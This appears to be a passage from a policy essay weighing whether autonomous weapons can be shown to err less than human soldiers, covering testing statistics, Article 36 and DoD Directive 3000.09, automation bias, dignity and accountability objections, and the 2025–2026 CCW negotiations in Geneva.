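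Even with good records, it is easy to count the wrong thing. Jang analysed crash reports that companies must file with the American government and found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody in them, and so no passenger to injure. When Jang looked only at cars with people inside, the gap between machines and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone shrank by about 42 percent. Including empty cars makes driverless cars' crashes look milder than they are, though it does not affect how often they crash.

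Jang also found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies send a tow truck for any self-driving car that cannot resume driving by itself, even after a light bump, so the difference doesn't show that the self-driving cars suffered more damage.

A military comparison could go wrong in similar ways. If an army replaces sentries with robots and counts everyone who dies at its checkpoints, the total may fall because no soldiers are there to be killed. To find out whether the robots are better at telling attackers from lost drivers, the army has to count the harmless people shot. It also has to count them the same way for robots and soldiers, because a robot may log every shot while a unit of soldiers may report only the shootings that somebody complains about.

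War also lacks most of what made the car studies possible. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the places and years that the institute examined, so the researchers knew the human crash rate well. Companies have to report their crashes to the government, but not their mileage. Only Waymo published its mileage, so the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. If an army published its wrongful engagements but not its total engagements, outsiders couldn't calculate its error rate either.

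It is harder to gather evidence that a machine outperforms a human in war than on the road. An injured driver can call the police after a crash, and the car's recordings survive. A drone destroys itself and its recordings when it strikes, the witnesses may be dead, and the wreck may lie behind enemy lines. Armies also keep their error rates secret, partly because an enemy could exploit them. Enemies may deliberately try to make a weapon hit the wrong target, whereas other drivers may be careless but hardly ever try to make a Waymo hit someone.

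Another difficulty is that the argument requires people to show that an autonomous weapon is good enough before they use it. The public evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers comes from driving them among people for millions of miles. Waymo calls these crash figures a retrospective validation and uses separate methods to judge whether its cars are ready. Collecting the same kind of evidence for a weapon would mean using it to attack targets.

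### What states must do now

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Heller stresses that states must make this determination themselves rather than leave it to the companies that sell the weapons.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether it could lawfully use a weapon, but not whether the weapon does better than soldiers. An inaccurate rifle can be lawful, and so can an autonomous weapon that makes more mistakes than a sentry, if commanders can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. The article does not set a permitted error rate or require the state to publish its findings. A state can therefore comply with it without meeting Heller's standard.

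The words "in some or all circumstances" are still useful because they allow a reviewer to find the robot lawful on a fortified border strip but unlawful on a road into a town. This fits Heller's demand that the state prove its case for each situation separately.

The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before the armed forces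 use it.

The directive rightly demands tests against an adaptive enemy, which cover some of the cases that an ordinary test range leaves out. But it doesn't say how many trials are enough or require a comparison with soldiers. It also leaves officials a lot of room to interpret "appropriate." Independent people must design and check trials on the scale that the rule of three requires, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut about half its staff.

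### Meaningful human certification

Many critics want states to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Heller takes the usual definition of meaningful control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on these weapons. Under this definition, a person must understand the situation around the target, be able to react when it changes, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

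Heller thinks that people in battle cannot do this. The more reliable a machine proves, the less its operators check it, and neither expertise nor warnings prevent this. An operator who watches constantly becomes overloaded, while one who waits for an alarm has to go from boredom to a life-and-death decision within seconds. He says control becomes impossible with a swarm of drones.

He would replace control with *meaningful human certification*, a term he takes from M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics who once flew fighters for the US Navy. Her 2019 article in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes two layers of certification. People first certify that a target is lawful and state the conditions under which the weapon may attack it. They also certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than a person would. People do both before the attack,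 when they have time to think.

Some existing weapons already do better than a person. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building more than 1,000 miles away with an error of only metres, and Cummings considers it far more accurate than a pilot. But it attacks targets that people have chosen and mapped beforehand, and few targets are like that. For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, she wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to certify an autonomous weapon, because engineers could not predict when recognition software would mislabel something, such as a school bus lying on its side. Self-driving cars have improved greatly since then, so her low opinion of them is out of date. Her point about certification holds up better, because the best evidence for the cars came only after they were on the road.

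Heller asks that the weapon comply at least as well as soldiers do. Cummings sets a stricter standard for attacks on moving or unexpected targets, where she wants proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances." A weapon that meets her standard is easier to test, however. If soldiers err in 0.5 percent of cases and the robot in 0.1 percent, testing each on about 2,300 harmless cars would probably reveal the difference. If the robot errs in 0.4 percent, the army would have to test each on more than 50,000.

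Certification answers part of the case against autonomous weapons. The officer who approves the robot in the afternoon is likely to think more clearly than the sentry at two in the morning. But an officer who thinks clearly can still lack information. The people who approved the bombing of the Chinese embassy chose the wrong building even though they were not under fire. Cummings herself notes that teams usually plan such missions days or weeks ahead and that a senior official consults lawyers before approving the target. If officers wrongly certify a robot, every copy will have the same flaw.

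Heller also expects the people who activate a weapon to take their time and judge whether "a previously used autonomous weapon functioned reliably enough" for another mission. That is sensible for later missions, but before the first one they have only test results. An army could begin with targets such as unoccupied radar stations, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, but success there would be little evidence of how the robot would act toward drivers.

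Who certifies the weapon also matters. Heller places the burden of proof on the state but does not say who decides whether the state has met it. If the army that wants the weapon also runs the trials and keeps the results secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the certification was careful. Cummings would require both manufacturers and armed forces to certify their weapons to international standards, which do not yet exist. She also wants the United States to stop protecting arms manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. Independent inspectors with security clearance could examine the trials without publishing them, much as the insurance institute checked Waymo's claims, but a state at war may refuse to let them in.

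A navy might be able to show that an autonomous gun defending a ship on the open sea does better than a human crew. It can fire hundreds of target drones at the gun in different weather, test it on thousands of radar tracks of harmless aircraft, and give human crews the same tracks. An army might be able to do the same for a fortified border road that it has watched for years. At a checkpoint in a town captured last week, the army would first have to leave the robot in place for 60 nights with its gun disconnected, and the results might not apply if the town changed in the meantime.

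## From better performance to delegation

Suppose the army's trials, run with the gun disconnected, show that robots would wrongly fire on 17 cars a year, compared with 20 for the sentries. Handing the decision to the robots would spare three cars a year. But the army might spare more by keeping people in charge and changing how they work. Some objections to delegation have nothing to do with the number of mistakes. A less deadly way of fighting could also lead to more wars.

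### Remote control and shorter shifts

An army can remove a sentry's fear for his own life by letting him control the gun from a safe room. He can watch a car come closer before he decides whether to fire, and a colleague can look at the same screen. This gives him much of the freedom to wait that Arkin claims for robots.

Drone operators still get tired. Sparrow writes that flying drones such as the Predator is extremely boring most of the time, and that pilot fatigue and error remain a significant cause of accidents. Distance doesn't reliably protect operators from psychological strain either. Heller cites one study in which drone operators had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of crewed aircraft, and another that found no relevant difference.

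The Predator crew in the Uruzgan attack of February 2010 were eager to strike, even though they were far away and in no danger. They followed the convoy for three and a half hours from an air base in Nevada. In the transcript of their conversation, they search for rifles and doubt the analysts who report children. One complains that the analysts are quicker to call out children than weapons. The general who investigated the attack called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional.

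The crew believed they were protecting American soldiers near the convoy, so they may have been afraid for other people. Software would not have had the crew's hope of finding rifles. But the analysts had already seen the children, so a direct line from them to the ground commander might have prevented the attack without taking the decision away from anyone.

Remote control also makes it easier to relieve people. The infantrymen on the firing range became worse at choosing targets after only 49 minutes of a dull task, so shifts at the screen would have to be short. One building could house the operators for several checkpoints, and a fresh operator could take over within seconds instead of driving up a dangerous road at night. Still, rest and distance cannot prevent the 12 sentry mistakes that have nothing to do with emotion or fatigue. When an army has nobody to spare, as may happen in a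 long battle, a machine's endurance is a real advantage.

Remote control isn't possible everywhere. Sparrow points out that long-range drones send so much data by satellite that an army can fly only a limited number at once, and that an enemy would probably attack the satellites early in a major war. A submarine has to stay silent to avoid detection, so nobody can steer an uncrewed one in combat. In air-to-air fighting, people may be too slow. These are good military reasons for autonomy, but they don't apply to a checkpoint, where an operator can control the weapon by cable from 200 metres away.

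### Software that can block a shot

Arkin's governor stops a robot from firing, but an army could fit similar software to a gun that only a person can fire. The sentry would choose the target and pull the trigger, and the software would block the shot if it recognised a protected person or place. Such software could have kept the weapons locked on the gunship over Kunduz until someone loaded the list of protected sites.

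If the software recognises 60 percent of the harmless cars that sentries try to fire on, it would block 12 of the sentries' 20 wrongful shootings. The remaining 8 would be fewer than half of the robots' 17. The real share might be lower than 60 percent, because the software may misclassify the same cars that a frightened sentry does, just as the metal sickles in Kunar could have misled both.

Such software will also block some shots at real attackers, which could get the sentry killed, so an army would probably give him an override button. If he overrides half of the blocks on harmless cars, he hits 14 of them instead of 8. He might also become less careful because he expects the software to catch his mistakes. If he tries to fire on 40 harmless cars instead of 20 but never overrides a block, he hits 16. If he does both, he hits 28, more than he would without the software.

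### Automation bias

The careless sentry shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without examining it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when the Patriot crew in 2003 believed the label on the British Tornado. It can also lead them to overlook something because the machine did not point it out. A sentry who gets no warning about a car may take this as permission to fire.

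Automation bias is the main weakness of having a person check a machine. In Project Maven, an American programme, a person could approve 80 targets an hour, and Schwarz and Renic quote a description of the work as a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" Staying alert for mistakes gets harder as the machine improves. If a machine proposes 80 targets an hour and one in ten is wrong, the operator sees eight mistakes an hour and has good reason to stay suspicious. If only one in a thousand is wrong, he sees one mistake every twelve and a half hours, among 999 proposals that he was right to accept.

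People can also trust a machine too little, as the operators on the Vincennes did when they missed what their own system showed. Telling a crew to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to dismiss correct information. A more promising method is for the sentry to record his own judgment before the software shows him its label, and to look again if the two disagree. An army could also mix invented targets into the real ones, without connecting them to any weapon, and count how many an operator approves. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way. Both methods take time that a sentry facing a fast car does not have.

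A sentry who prevents only 1 of the robot's 17 wrongful shootings has still saved someone, so a human check can be useful even when people approve almost everything. Some defenders conclude instead that the army might as well let the machine decide. The greater danger is that an army will buy a worse machine because it counts on a person to check it. Suppose a robot would wrongly fire on 30 cars a year, and the army accepts it because it expects sentries to stop 15 of these shootings. If they stop only 3, the robot fires on 27 harmless cars, and the sentries would have done better alone. The army therefore has to measure how many mistakes its sentries catch.

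### Dignity and respect

Christof Heyns opposed delegation even to a machine more accurate than people. He thought a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force. Heller quotes him as saying that letting a machine decide may amount to treating the victim as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Philosophers call such objections *deontological*, meaning they concern what people owe one another whatever the outcome.

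Heller replies that this description fits much of modern warfare. Bomber crews cannot see the people they hit. Artillery fires back at guns located by radar, and drones have killed groups of unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern. He also doubts that victims care what kills them. Someone hit by a missile cannot tell whether a person or software chose him, and might prefer a machine that kills quickly and has no racial hatred.

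These comparisons are a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons degrade people in a way no other weapon does. But someone who thinks that every person deserves a human decision could accept all the comparisons and conclude that killing unidentified men for their pattern of behaviour is also wrong.

Schwarz and Renic answer that none of their arguments requires soldiers to be good. They discuss reconnaissance by fire, which Heller uses as a comparison, in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing whom they will hit. Such soldiers know nothing about the particular target but know what it means to kill a person, while a machine has neither kind of knowledge. They add that the older weapons Heller cites, such as the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo, choose from a much narrower range of targets.

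Knowing who a target is does differ from knowing what killing means, but this distinction does not explain why the second kind of knowledge matters to the person who dies. If that knowledge sometimes makes soldiers hold fire, it matters for the same reason compassion does, and its value depends on how often they do so. If it never changes what soldiers do, the objection is only about the attitude with which they kill, and it is harder to see why a civilian should die for the sake of that attitude.

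Sparrow gives the most careful version. He points out that Arkin's test, whether robots do better than people, assumes a consequentialist ethics, in which only outcomes count. Sparrow instead draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people owe each other a kind of personal regard even when they fight. On this view, an attacker may kill an enemy soldier but must still treat him as a person, and Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons fails to meet this requirement.

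Sparrow admits that the strongest form of his argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a tool of the commander who sends it, what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Customs about an enemy's dead body also vary between societies, yet most people think it wrong to desecrate one. Sparrow considers this weaker foundation sufficient for a ban. In an earlier essay that Heller cites, however, he saw no clear reason why a commander who sends a robot could not have the same relationship to the enemy as a bombardier has to people thousands of feet below. If so, the commander may show as much respect as the bombardier.

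### The price in civilian lives

Anyone who holds a deontological objection to autonomous weapons without exceptions has to accept that more civilians may die. Heller considers this the most fundamental problem with such views, since they would forbid the weapons even if they caused less suffering. Some defenders of these views openly accept this, while others are more flexible. Heller quotes the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons because machines cannot act for the right reasons, but think that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override this objection. Sparrow also accepts that killing fewer noncombatants would be a strong case for using the weapons, at least if one judges by consequences.

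Schwarz and Renic object to how Heller frames this choice, because he assumes that anyone can straightforwardly count the harms autonomous weapons would cause and prevent. They also think he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. Heller cited a system with "nearly 95% certainty" to argue that machines will tell real guns from fake ones better than people will. Schwarz and Renic traced the figure to a company's promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

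This is a fair criticism of Heller's evidence, but it doesn't answer the hypothetical case. If good trials did show 17 wrongful engagements instead of 20, a critic would still have to say whether the principle matters more than the lives of three carloads of people. Heller calls the claim that killing by machine is unethical "an article of faith", and Schwarz and Renic use the same phrase for the claim that machines will one day outperform people, which, unlike the ethical claim, can be tested.

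Accuracy protects civilians but not enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an attacker to kill. Sparrow's argument is about respect for these soldiers. A state could answer much of it by letting machines attack ships, radars and missiles but not choose people as targets. The state would lose little at first, because machines are best at recognising such objects, but it would lose more if machines also became better than soldiers at judging people.

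### Who answers for a death

Sparrow counts a weapon as autonomous only if some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. In earlier work he argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that nobody can be when such a weapon does the killing. The programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the victim, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

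Heller thinks critics exaggerate this gap. One worry is that so many people build and operate a weapon that nobody can find the guilty one. But international criminal law can hold a commander responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his effective control. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under his control. By the same reasoning, a court could convict the head of a company for a crime by one of its programmers if the head consciously disregarded clear warnings.

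This works well when someone is at fault but nobody can identify them. It is less useful when everyone acted carefully and the robot still shot the lost driver. A sentry who shot the driver by an honest and reasonable mistake may not be guilty of a crime either, so the criminal law might treat the two deaths alike.

Heller also accepts that a court may be unable to convict a commander the first time a subordinate commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, because the commander had no reason to expect it. He says that the same is true of the first crime by a human subordinate, and that after one crime the commander has been warned. But a thousand robots running identical software could fail on the same night, and all the shootings could happen before the commander had any warning.

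Wilson thinks respect requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for taking a life and be able to state the reasons, not just that there be someone to punish. At an inquiry, a sentry can explain why he thought the driver was a bomber, though he may misremember or lie. If a robot fired, its log may show only that it labelled the car an attacker with 97 percent certainty. The officer who approved the robot can explain why he trusted it on this road, but not why it fired on this driver.

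A commander who doesn't understand a weapon can also more easily say that he could not have foreseen what it did. The law could remove this excuse by holding him responsible for choosing to use a weapon whose effects he could not predict.

### Fewer deaths in each war, but perhaps more wars

Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that democratic governments may find it easier to go to war if machines fight in place of soldiers and fewer soldiers die. Noel Sharkey argued that fear of casualties has been a major restraint on American military action since Vietnam. Heller thinks the critics understate the problem, because the public's concern for foreign civilians is also a restraint, and autonomous weapons would weaken it if they killed fewer civilians. He cites experiments in two Western countries in which people supported military action less when more foreign civilians died,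 even if these civilians belonged to a different religion.

A small increase in the number of wars could cancel the benefit. Suppose that in each war 1,000 civilians die because attackers mistake them for enemies, and another 1,000 die as lawful side effects of attacks, roughly the proportions CNA found for American operations in Afghanistan. If machines reduce the deaths from mistakes by 15 percent, as in the checkpoint example, the total falls from 2,000 to 1,850. About 8 percent more wars of the same size would bring the total back to 2,000. If machines halved the deaths from mistakes, it would take a third more wars to cancel the benefit. The calculation leaves out soldiers, whose deaths might fall much further.

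Nobody knows how much more often governments would fight. The experiments measured what people say about imaginary wars, and a dictator may care less about public opinion. Heller also points out that the objection applies to every weapon that protects its user, including sniper rifles and bombers that fly out of reach. A ban would also put the soldiers of countries that defend themselves, such as Ukraine, at greater risk. He quotes the legal scholars Anderson and Waxman, who compare giving up such protection to holding people hostage to pressure politicians.

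Remote control protects soldiers in the same way, so this objection favors it over autonomy only because each remotely controlled weapon needs its own operator. A government that needs a thousand trained operators for a thousand drones can't expand a war as fast as one that needs only the drones.

Heller does not think any of this justifies a ban. But he concedes that machines that obey the law well may make war more common, and he ends his article by calling this a tragedy. He writes that it is right to make war more humane and "even more right" to end it, but that making war more humane makes it harder to end.

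### The ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons

The ICRC called in 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and its president repeated the call with the UN Secretary-General in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, either because of their design or because of how people use them. Such a ban could therefore allow a machine on the open sea but forbid the same machine in a town.

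The ICRC points out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of any autonomous weapon are unlikely to know exactly what it will strike. Such a ban therefore needs a threshold, or it would cover almost all of these weapons. In November the ICRC contrasted them with a bullet, which follows a predictable path, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

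A bullet goes where the sentry aims it, but nobody can be sure beforehand which car a frightened sentry will aim at. The robot replaces both the gun and the sentry's judgment. The ICRC finds the robot unpredictable compared with the gun, while Heller finds it potentially better than the sentry. A fair assessment would have to compare the robot with the gun and the person who fires it together.

### The wording of the Geneva draft

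The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts, the GGE, drafted possible rules for the member states to consider. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also says that states should make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control these effects. They can do this by limiting

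- the types of target
- how long the weapon operates
- the area in which it operates
- how many attacks it can make by itself

Under the draft, states should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission settings without human involvement, for example by learning during operation, and that people can switch it off in time or it disables itself. States should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft does not specify how.

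The rule concerns effects, so a commander would not have to predict the weapon's every move. He might not know which of twenty tanks a drone will attack, but if there is nothing else in the area and the drone can attack only once, he knows it will hit one tank at most. At the checkpoint, a similar limit could keep the robot from firing more than once a night, but not from firing on a lost driver. The army would still have to show that its commander can anticipate whom the robot will attack there.

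The draft also holds machines to a fixed standard instead of comparing them with soldiers. A robot that makes fewer mistakes than human sentries would still be illegal if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects, while a more error-prone robot could be legal if its users understood it well and confined it to a place with few civilians. The standard is loose, though, since the draft gives no number for "adequately".

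The rules changed in 2026, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the July draft. That draft kept the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for a treaty but wanted it to forbid weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk harming civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

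The ICRC also regretted that the July draft had dropped a rule limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object. The rule would make targeting depend much less on interpreting what people are doing, the task in which the weapon's mistakes are hardest to foresee.

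The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript, but states can agree to a text and still read it differently. In another UN transcript, Turkey put on record that "control" and "human judgment" add nothing to existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites the outlet's earlier report that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. Without that requirement, the text would leave more room for delegation.

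### The conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the draft. They need unanimity, so any one state can block a decision. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work out a possible accord by 2028, but the states did not commit to making it binding.

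The roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules argued that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems that existing law doesn't solve, according to Guardian reporting cited in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC, which also supports binding rules, fears that weapons built to attack people will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

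The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The United States said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, but would not accept a binding treaty. According to RBC-Ukraine, it proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. An adviser at Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on whole treaties in 15 months.

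The American and Russian reasons were clearer at the previous review conference, in December 2021. HotNews reported in *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”* that both countries, along with India, doubted that a new treaty was needed, and that the United States had earlier cited benefits such as precision. In 2026 some states again argued that the existing law of war is enough. The Associated Press also describes a Russian and American military interest in having more freedom to develop such weapons.

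Israel's reasons are less well documented. Neither The News nor Khaama Press explains its opposition in 2026. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among countries with major arms manufacturers that oppose limits. That suggests a commercial and military motive but does not show what the Israeli government thinks about the errors of soldiers and machines.

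Other states took positions in between. Antena 3 lists European and NATO countries among those willing to support a new protocol, but reports that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did for their 2008 treaty. In 2021 diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if the countries that make autonomous weapons did not join. Campaigners pointed to landmines and cluster munitions, which they said most of the world now treats as outlawed.
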